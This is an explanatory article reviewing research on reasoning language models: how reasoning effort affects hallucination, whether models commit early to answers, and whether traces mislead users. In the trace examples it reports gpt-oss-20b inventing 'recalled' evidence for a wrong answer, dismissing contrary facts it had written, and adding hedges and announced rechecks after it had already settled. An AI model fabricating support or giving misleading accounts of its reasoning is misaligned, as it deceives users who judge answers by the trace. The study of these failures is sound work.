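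GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell and then rose as reasoning effort increased, so a single trend line would be misleading. It answered 82% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly without thinking, 41% at low effort and more than 55% at high effort. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, it declined to answer many questions it could not get right, but with thousands more it answered some of them anyway.

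### A limit on what computation can add

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the plateau in accuracy. They consider "arbitrary facts", for which the correct answer is equally likely to be any of m candidates and the answers to other questions provide no clue. A model can know such an answer only if training left some trace of it in the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while the model answers.

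Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let W be the weights, T the text the model produces while reasoning and R its final reply. The model produces T from the question and W, and R from the question and T. At no point does the truth enter again, so:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; W)

The data-processing inequality implies that reasoning cannot add information about A that the weights lacked, just as a copy of a photograph cannot add detail that the original lacked. This holds for traces of any length and for voting among many attempts.

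A second result, Fano's inequality, turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. With information measured in bits:

accuracy ≤ (I(A; W) + 1) / log₂ m

For a birthday, m is 365 and log₂ m is about 8.5. If the weights hold no information about the date, the formula limits accuracy to about 12%. This bound is loose, since a blind guess is right only about 0.3% of the time, but longer reasoning can't raise either number. A model that still answers 60% of such questions must get at least 48% of all the questions wrong.

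This limit doesn't apply to mathematics, because the question determines the answer and the model only has to work it out. A search engine also removes the limit by supplying information that isn't in the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged, and the hallucination ratio rose by more than 10 points.

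The theorem is a limited explanation. It doesn't predict that a model will answer more questions as it thinks longer, and the researchers acknowledge that they only observed this. Real questions are also seldom purely arbitrary, since a model can often narrow down a date from what it knows about the person. Most importantly, the theorem sets a ceiling without showing how close a model's first answer comes to it. If the weights hold a fact that the model fails to retrieve at first, thinking could still help a great deal.

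### Recalling what the weights hold

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning often makes a model's factual answers more accurate. They tested each model with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same, and asked mostly simple questions that required a single fact. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this rate for all three models on both tests, and in some cases nearly doubled it. A user normally receives one answer, though, and the gain for single answers was often smaller.

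To see what the reasoning contributed, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. The model did worse when the phrase appeared only once, so the length itself helped, probably because each extra token gives the model another round of internal computation. On the SimpleQA questions, performance across many attempts improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

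The content of the traces helped too. Without reasoning, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal. It could do so, still without reasoning, when the researchers gave it the facts it had listed in an earlier trace, which included the first nine kings but not the answer. Across many attempts, facts like these accounted for most of the benefit. On a single attempt they seem to have mattered less, since ordinary traces scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two tests, not far above the filler. Readers who judge an answer by its reasoning see only the words, but much of the gain in accuracy came from computation that the words do not show.

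Reasoning traces can also contain false facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace with a search engine. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared traces for the same question and found a smaller gap in the same direction. Part of that gap could be noise, and a false fact might reflect poor knowledge rather than cause the wrong answer. Selecting only traces whose facts were all correct would still have raised accuracy on the SimpleQA questions from 27.9% to 31.3%.

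The gains are much larger for facts that a model has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly from facts it had not encoded. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the first kind but only 5–15% of the second. This roughly fits the theorem, although a model should be able to recover an arbitrary fact missing from its weights only by luck. The 5–15% may include lucky guesses, facts the model could infer and facts the test wrongly classed as missing.

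Current models may not use their reasoning well for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models recalled more facts when explicitly prompted to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Further training also improved their recall. The plateau that Zhao and colleagues measured is therefore partly due to how developers trained those models, and later training could change it.

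### Questions about things that do not exist

A model has nothing to recall about a term or name invented for a test. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 such terms and names, including "Entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that did not appear in a collection of over two trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it began or took place, and where. Their hallucination rate is the share of replies that treat the thing as real.

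Reasoning models did badly on invented terms. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the failure rate was about 47% for gpt-oss-20b at low effort and 45% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two smaller models without such reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had rates of 11% and 7%, but Gemma 3 12B, which also lacks it, reached 69%. These models differ in size, training data and many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the difference.

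Earlier work had similar findings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers up to June 2025 and described several that found more hallucination in reasoning models, especially on questions with no answer. It also warned that reasoning models' errors can be harder to notice because the text around them is more structured and coherent. The widely discussed error rates of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also date from 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest.

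Jung and Gonen changed the effort setting of a single model, gpt-oss-20b, and got the opposite result from Zhao and colleagues. The model treated fewer invented things as real at medium effort than at low effort, for every kind of question. But at medium effort it often reasoned until it hit the token limit and never replied, and the published rates leave those cases out. The last column below shows the lowest and highest possible rates for all questions, depending on how the model would have answered the ones it didn't finish.

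| Question about an invented term | Rate at low effort | Rate at medium effort, finished replies only | Replies finished at medium effort | Possible rate at medium effort, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% | 2.4–4.5% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% | 33.0–52.5% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% | 15.6–64.5% |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 10.8–86.2% |

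Questions about meaning are the only ones on which medium effort comes out ahead whatever the missing replies would have been. For invented names of events, works and places, none of the four comparisons passes this test. The worst case is unlikely, so medium effort may have helped, but the figures for dates and places can't establish that. Jung and Gonen did not report a rate for high effort because the model finished so few replies, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a 25-point rise between low and high effort.

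The two studies also use different kinds of questions. The award and the winner in a SimpleQA question are real, so a model that keeps searching its memory will find related names and years that it can combine into a plausible answer. With an invented term, a longer search may turn up nothing, which gives the model more evidence that the term doesn't exist. Jung and Gonen suggest that longer thinking may partly explain their result by improving recall. That could be right if better recall helps a model detect gaps in its knowledge, but neither study tests the idea.

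The instructions also differed. Zhao and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure, and at low effort it often followed that instruction. Jung and Gonen asked about the invented things without that instruction, mostly in words that assumed they existed, so at low effort the model already answered most questions about places. That left less room for the share of questions it answered to rise, and more room for it to fall. An experiment that used both kinds of question with the same instructions and a much higher token limit could distinguish between these explanations.

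### Current models

For newer models, the most useful evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), in which the independent company Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's results include accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

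The "hallucination rate" here is not the hallucination ratio that Zhao and colleagues used. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by the questions the model failed to answer correctly, while Zhao and colleagues divide them by all questions. To convert one into the other:

hallucination ratio = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The difference can be large. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% and an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 63.6% and 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 23.8% of all questions wrongly, and Fable 5 about 22.0%. The published hallucination rate rose by nine points, while wrong answers rose by fewer than two per hundred questions and correct answers rose by about the same amount.

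Results at different effort levels are available mainly for the highest settings, where extra effort changes scores little. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5's accuracy at 56% with high effort and 57% one setting higher. In its later results, moving to the highest setting raised Claude Opus 5 from 60% to 61%, and Fable 5.1 from 67% to 68% on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis also gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 one setting higher. Differences this small could be due to chance or rounding. The figures also come from lists of leading results, which do not show how much the same models gained from moderate reasoning compared with none.

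Current models do not necessarily give more wrong answers at higher effort. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort ranked second by net score, with 48. It missed the top three for accuracy, though the next-lower effort setting made it. These rankings from Artificial Analysis imply that Opus 5.5 gave fewer wrong answers at maximum effort but no more correct ones. Grok-3 mini showed a similar pattern in the earlier study.

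Differences between models are far larger than differences between neighbouring effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Developers can evidently change how readily a model guesses, and scoring that rewards a guess over an abstention is one likely influence.

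The leading models on version 1.1 differ sharply in this respect. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort answers 68% correctly and about 22% wrongly. Someone who uses Fable 5.1 instead of Gemini 4 Carbon therefore gets about nine more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones per hundred questions, and has to work out which answers are wrong.

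## Do models build their reasoning around an early answer?

Zhao and colleagues measured how far into its reasoning trace gpt-oss-20b first mentioned a wrong answer that it went on to give. On SimpleQA, the average was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, it fell from 68.2% to 26.3%. The wrong answer then kept recurring, more often at high effort, and the model often invented details to support it. The researchers see signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that favour an existing belief. Terry Green's fingerprint charts developed similarly, from an early conclusion to selective support and growing confidence.

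Percentages can mislead here because high-effort traces are much longer. If a trace grows from 300 tokens to 2,400, in line with the eightfold growth that Zhao and colleagues report for this model, the wrong answer first appears after about 137 tokens at low effort and about 413 at high effort. The text after that point grows from about 163 tokens to nearly 2,000. On these figures, the model takes three times as long to first mention the answer it will eventually give, but then writes far more after mentioning it. The positions cover only wrong answers, and correct ones may appear just as early and recur just as often.

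### A year that became almost certain

One SimpleQA question asks when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist in Toronto, became a fellow of the AI society AAAI. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, but declined to answer.

At high effort, the model first suggested 2008 and 2004. It then wrote that AAAI had named its first fellows in 2001, which is false and rules out the correct year, 1993. It introduced 2005 with a question mark and soon wrote "maybe in 2005". Next it "recalled" a sentence announcing the award, an entry on Mylopoulos's CV and a list on the society's website. Between these it wrote that it was "not fully certain" and "not entirely sure". By the end it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005. The trace mentions 2005 more than 20 times and never mentions 1993.

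The model had instructions to answer only when sure, which probably explains why it kept announcing checks. It had no search engine, so each check was only another attempt to remember.

A FRAMES question shows how the model can write down evidence against its answer and then disregard it. The question asks for the main villain of the game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* released ten years earlier. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, so the answer is Handsome Jack, the villain of *Borderlands 2* (2012). The model assumed a 2024 release, picked a game from 2014 and named an alien spaceship as its villain. Late in the trace, it wrote that *Borderlands 2* came out ten years before a 2022 release, then objected that 2022 "is not 10 years prior" and moved on. At low effort, it had declined to answer.

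Zhao and colleagues chose these traces as illustrations, and the average positions don't show how many other traces follow the same pattern. Whether a model mentions an answer also doesn't reliably show whether it has settled on that answer.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Researchers can look for an early answer in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. A probe is a simple statistical tool that predicts something from those numbers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each kind, they took 500 questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the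 other. This difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point that way.

The table gives the probes' AUC, the chance that a question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than one it later answers "no". An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the published accuracy changes, averaged over the five models.

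| Type of question | AUC before any reasoning | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Is a statement about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

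The probes did worst on logic, where reasoning helped most. On the first two kinds of question, they predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written a word, and reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy. A high AUC alone does not show bias, though, because a probe should also be able to predict the answer when the model knows it. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts, such as "impossible", that determine the answer in context.

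To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the model's activations as the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering changed answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction. In one case the model had correctly rejected a statement about the footballer Lionel Messi. Steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the statement. In other cases the model wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The researchers kept steering through the final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

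Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of correct answers changed. But when they supplied reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task. Flawed reasoning could therefore change answers that the models could reach without any reasoning.

None of the five is a reasoning model. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on a reasoning model, the probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. Probes could sometimes detect the decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering reversed it in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model then often justified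 the new decision in its trace.

Two papers from November 2026 warn against assuming that a model has decided on an answer as soon as a probe can read it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares probe results with the answers a model gives when forced to reply partway through its reasoning. The forced answers usually became reliably correct only near the end of the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* cites research in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the reasoning finished.

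### Following the leading answer through a trace

Researchers can also interrupt a trace at fixed checkpoints and see which answer the model favours. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) did this in *The Image Still Has a Say*, using multiple-choice questions about images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, had reasoned about and answered wrongly. They gave the model 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each trace and scored every option at each checkpoint. They counted the model as committed from the first checkpoint at which its eventual wrong answer scored highest and stayed highest from then on. The model had committed by the midpoint in 33.8% of errors, averaged over five sets of questions.

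On average the correct option started slightly ahead, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong one. After a quarter of the reasoning the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead. Calling so small a lead a "commitment" probably overstates it. In the remaining two-thirds of errors, the wrong option took its lasting lead only in the second half of the reasoning, so early commitment doesn't explain most of these mistakes. Since Pan and colleagues examined only errors, their figure can't show whether the model settles earlier when it is wrong than when it is right.

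Their next experiment comes closer to the fingerprint case. They replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one to measure how much the original had supported each option. Over the trace, the image's support for the correct option grew from 0.036 to 0.074 and its support for the wrong one shrank from 0.026 to 0.015, yet the model still gave the wrong answer. When the researchers shifted part of the model's attention from the text to the image, for the final answer only, accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of model and test, by 2.6 percentage points on average.

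Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested three models, including gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Confidence usually rose in a single jump. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise after one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. It came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the test, but often only 13–23% of the way through those of Google's Gemma 4.

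Text after the boundary had little effect on the answer. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers there, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs on a set of competition problems. When they instead altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the first case the model could still read its intact earlier work. Many of the later sentences hedged or announced a recheck, so a reader could easily mistake them for a real test of the answer.

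Committing to an answer partway through the reasoning differs from starting with a hunch. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and traces that raised its confidence only slightly. In the traces they kept, the model needed the early steps. Any padding it added after settling on an answer was wasted, but that doesn't necessarily mean the answer was biased.

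### How a belief shapes the reasoning

Selective support is harder to measure than an early answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, began by asking three small models multiple-choice questions without any reasoning. They treated the probability of each option as the model's initial belief and calculated how evenly the model spread its belief over the options:

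H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is 1 if the model gives all options the same probability and close to 0 if it strongly favours one. With five options, H is about 0.14 if the model gives one option 96% and the others 1% each.

The researchers then compared this number with the reasoning. When Mistral-7B had a strong initial belief about a commonsense question, it explained the favoured answer more and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Its reasoning was also more likely to end at the original answer, and when it had been confident in a wrong answer, it tended to stay wrong. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0%. On a set of mathematics problems, reasoning improved the accuracy of all three models, in one case from 24.4% to 52.8%. Wan and colleagues suggest that initial beliefs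 matter less in mathematics because it relies on formal rules.

These are correlations, and a model may argue for an answer because the answer is well supported. Unlike Green in the Mayfield case, who kept adding detail to a conclusion he was sure of, Mistral-7B wrote less when it was more certain.

A model can grow more confident in an answer whether or not the answer is good. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked the probability of "yes" through the reasoning on paired questions, in nine combinations of model and dataset. As the reasoning went on, the model became more confident in whichever answer it was already leaning towards. The result was confidently fair in some pairs and confidently biased in others.

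Reasoning can also lead a model to get a fact wrong that it otherwise gets right. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of them a reasoning model. A much larger model marked the answers and, for each wrong one, identified the step where the reasoning went wrong. If that step contained a factual error, the larger model turned the fact into a separate question, which the researchers gave to the small model without the earlier reasoning. The small model answered correctly in nearly 70% of these cases.

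That figure probably overstates the influence of the earlier reasoning. If a model gets a fact right half the time, it will often fail once and succeed on a second attempt regardless of context. Asking again with the original reasoning still in place would show how much of the 70% comes from chance. The larger model's rewording may also have made some questions easier. Misleading context doesn't have to be an early answer, since any false or distracting step could cause the error.

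### When the first guess is wrong

A reasoning model often abandons its first guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the answers models gave immediately with those they gave after reasoning. They found that DeepSeek-R1, when counting characters in Chinese, was right 55.8% of the time without reasoning and 99.2% with it. A smaller model trained on its output improved from 17.3% to 73.3%.

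DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 32% more on that task when its first guess was further from its final answer. Dang and colleagues conclude that a conflict between the first guess and later reasoning triggers extra reflection, much of it redundant. Scalena and colleagues found something similar when gpt-oss-20b solved math problems. Before the commitment boundary, the model often held a different answer with high confidence and then dropped it. Traces with such a switch averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those where the model went straight to its final answer. A long trace can therefore mean that the model corrected itself, but length alone doesn't show this.

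Models also recover from some errors in their reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected 29.3% of early errors, carried 33.5% through to the answer, and bypassed the other 37.2%. They carried through 22.5% of late errors. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case in which reasoning rarely helps. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because walking would leave the car at home. In 210 runs with five different system prompts, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. Thinking was switched on in half of the runs, and nine of the ten correct answers came from that half. A first attempt with a limit of 1,024 tokens made thinking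 look much more helpful than it was, because 31 runs hit the limit before the model recommended anything.

Jo also used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to see what Qwen3-8B favoured just before it gave its recommendation. In five of six runs that ended correctly, the oracle still read the answer as "walk", which was wrong. It gave that reading only 17% of the time on unrelated text. Six runs of one question are weak evidence, but they suggest a model can sometimes switch from a wrong answer very late.

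Early answers are also often right. Without reasoning, the five models that Cox and colleagues tested judged social behaviour correctly 79–90% of the time. Building its reasoning around such answers usually won't make a model less accurate. Cox and colleagues argue that this can be efficient, since a confident model gains little from working everything out again. But readers learn less from the reasoning than they might expect from its length.

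### Anchors, positions and trace length

Early commitment closely resembles anchoring, a human bias in which a first number or suggestion pulls a judgement towards it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar non-reasoning models on 30 items designed to trigger cognitive biases. Overall, the models tended to move in the opposite direction from the human bias, except on anchoring. The reasoning models were no less biased than the others, but the study can't establish that they were more biased, since the difference in the size of the bias was +0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074.

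Position bias is a preference that depends on where information or an option appears. Reasoning seems to reduce it in at least one setting. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly than others when researchers varied the position of the relevant document among several. The study compared types of model, so it doesn't show whether the same model becomes more or less sensitive to position as its trace grows.

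Comparing a model's long traces with its short ones would not show whether extra reasoning changes its bias, because the first answer can affect both the length and the bias. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values influence their estimates, found that Claude Opus 4.7's longer traces showed less bias on eight of nine questions. But the model tended to reason for longer when its first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, and those runs also ended with less bias, so the extra reasoning may not have reduced it. Longer reasoning could also falsely appear to increase bias, for instance if difficult questions led to both longer traces and greater reliance on the order of the options. An experimenter can avoid both errors by varying the reasoning effort on the same question.

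### The Mayfield identification beside a reasoning trace

| Stage | The Mayfield identification | gpt-oss-20b at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Green saw a real resemblance between two prints | The model suggested 2005 after 2008 and 2004 |
| Added support | Green marked five points and several Level 3 details that did not exist on the true source's finger | The model "recalled" an announcement, a CV entry and a web page |
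| Contrary evidence | Green attributed clear differences to a double touch | In the video-game question, the model wrote down the right dates and dismissed them |
| Confidence | Green approved the phrase "100% identification" | The model went from "maybe" to "fairly sure" |
| Challenge | Spanish police reported a negative comparison | The model only consulted its own memory again |

The two sequences differ from the start because Green had ten points of real similarity, while nothing in the trace gave the model a reason to prefer 2005 to 2008. The errors that Pan and colleagues studied are a better match, because in those cases too the evidence remained available and still favoured the right answer.

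The FBI Laboratory also had a reputation to defend. A model doesn't, but it can still favour its own more elaborate work. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose between its final answer and a different one it had given partway through its reasoning. They hid which was which and varied the order, yet the model chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. Unlike Green, who held on to his first conclusion, it rarely went back to its earlier answer, even when that was correct.

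A trace also may not cause the answer that follows it. Green seems to have relied on the Level 3 details, but the invented CV entry may not have influenced the answer. The higher effort setting could have made gpt-oss-20b more likely to guess, regardless of what it wrote in the trace. Researchers could test this by deleting the invented support from the trace and asking for the answer again.

Anyone can rerun a model from a clean start, whereas Green could not be made to forget Mayfield's print. The two runs on Mylopoulos leaned towards different years, 2012 and 2005, which suggests that both were guesses. Majority votes over separate runs reduced wrong answers because such guesses vary between runs. Reruns are less useful when the error comes from the model's weights, because every run shares them. Scalena and colleagues found that separate gpt-oss-20b traces for the same mathematics problem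 shared most of their intermediate guesses. A majority vote over Jo's runs would have given the wrong answer, telling the user to walk to the car wash.

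## Do users accept more wrong answers when they see the reasoning?

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's full reasoning trace accepted 54.0% of its wrong answers, and people who saw only the answers accepted 54.2%. The trace raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 75.0%. These results run against the hypothesis that seeing the reasoning makes people accept more wrong answers, and against the researchers' own conclusion. But the experiment was small, and explanations written to defend an answer did less well.

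### The same answers with five kinds of support

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted readers who could follow a scientific argument but couldn't easily check its result. Each participant saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Four of the eight answers were correct. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random for each participant. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a fixed $3 plus 25 cents for each right judgement.

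The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer, another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The other two groups read post-hoc explanations by a different DeepSeek model. One group's explanations supported the answer, while the other's gave reasons it might be correct and reasons it might be wrong.

The last column below gives discrimination (d′), calculated from the two acceptance rates.

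| What readers saw | Correct answers accepted (c) | Wrong answers accepted (w) | Wrong share of accepted answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

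Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". For traces, the figures support only the first part of that claim. Readers' threshold for accepting an answer dropped by about 0.2 standard deviations, which on its own would have led them to accept more wrong answers. But their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones (d′) more than tripled, which offset the effect on wrong answers and added to the effect on correct ones. Out of 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, readers with a trace would accept 73 more correct answers and one fewer wrong answer than readers without one.

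Palod and colleagues base their case against traces on a different comparison. People who saw a trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, compared with 46.9% in the group that read arguments for and against. The statistical models compare every other group with that one. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with a trace, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval, from 0.90 to 2.19, includes 1. Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) compared with showing no explanation. In their results, however, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They attribute this to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population and had lower false trust when they were shown more than the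 answer.

The one-sided explanation is a better example of persuasion. It raised c by almost 14 percentage points and w by about four, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high as with arguments for and against (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). Discrimination still appears to have improved compared with the bare answer, though by less than with the trace. The researchers had told the model to explain why each answer was correct, including the wrong ones, so the text probably left out any doubts. R1's raw trace could contain hesitation and false starts that would make a careful reader suspicious. The experiment did not test whether this explains the different results.

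### What 25 people per group can show

Each group made only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. If every judgement is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change from answer only to full trace is roughly −14 to +14 percentage points for w and +2 to +28 for c. The gain in d′ was 0.42, with an interval of about −0.1 to 0.9. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and some people accept answers more readily than others.

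So the experiment could easily have missed a rise of five or ten points in the acceptance of wrong answers. Its results suggest that traces are more likely to have helped than hindered users in telling right answers from wrong ones, but don't establish that they helped. Palod and colleagues also did not directly compare showing the trace with showing only the answer, as testing the hypothesis requires.

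The evidence is somewhat stronger for showing readers arguments for and against an answer. Readers who saw both accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as readers who saw only the answers, but more of the answers they accepted were right. The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower for readers who saw only the answer, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1 solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer were hypothetical slips, such as forgetting to halve a result. A reader could dismiss these after seeing that the rest of the argument avoided them. When an answer is wrong, the arguments against it might identify the actual mistake.

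Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they could not, they correctly judged 58.9% of answers with a trace and 46.7% without one. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did worse with a trace (63.6%) than without (80.0%). These groups are small, since each condition had only about 200 judgements split across three groups. Still, the pattern is plausible, because someone who already knows the answer has little to gain from a long derivation and may wrongly change their mind after reading it.

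### Traces that readers call helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They found the reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases and accepted the answer in 86.7% of those. We can calculate how many of those answers were right from the published percentages.

| Rating of the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
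|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones, but when they didn't find it helpful, they rejected most of the wrong answers. The trace group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore came almost entirely from cases where participants found the trace unhelpful.

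This does not show that a helpful trace makes people credulous, because participants gave the rating after deciding whether the answer was right, and someone who has just accepted an answer is likely to say its reasoning made sense. The ratings are also a poor guide to quality. About 55% of the traces that participants called helpful led to a correct answer, compared with 44% of the others. Participants called the one-sided explanation helpful most often (83.0% of the time), even though a different model had written it afterwards, so it could not show how R1 had reached the answer.

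### Overconfidence after reading a trace

Users often work out their own answer with a model's help rather than judge the model's answer. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Explaining Too Much?* by giving 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school entrance test, and a chatbot to help. They chose the problems so that the chatbot would get five right. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw a reasoning summary with each answer. A third group read a full trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer. At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved, and the researchers promised a bonus for an exact estimate.

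| | Answer only | Reasoning summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary made people trust the chatbot more without helping them solve more problems. Both groups used GPT-5, so the comparison is fair. Participants who saw the summary also took longer, averaging 59 minutes instead of 43, though they spent part of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

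People who read the full trace solved fewer problems but thought they had done as well as everyone else, so they overestimated their scores the most. This can't be attributed to the trace alone. Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for this group because GPT-5's raw traces are not available. The two models scored the same on the chosen problems, but they may have differed in how clear their explanations were. The button was another difference, because it let participants answer without seeing the model's choice.

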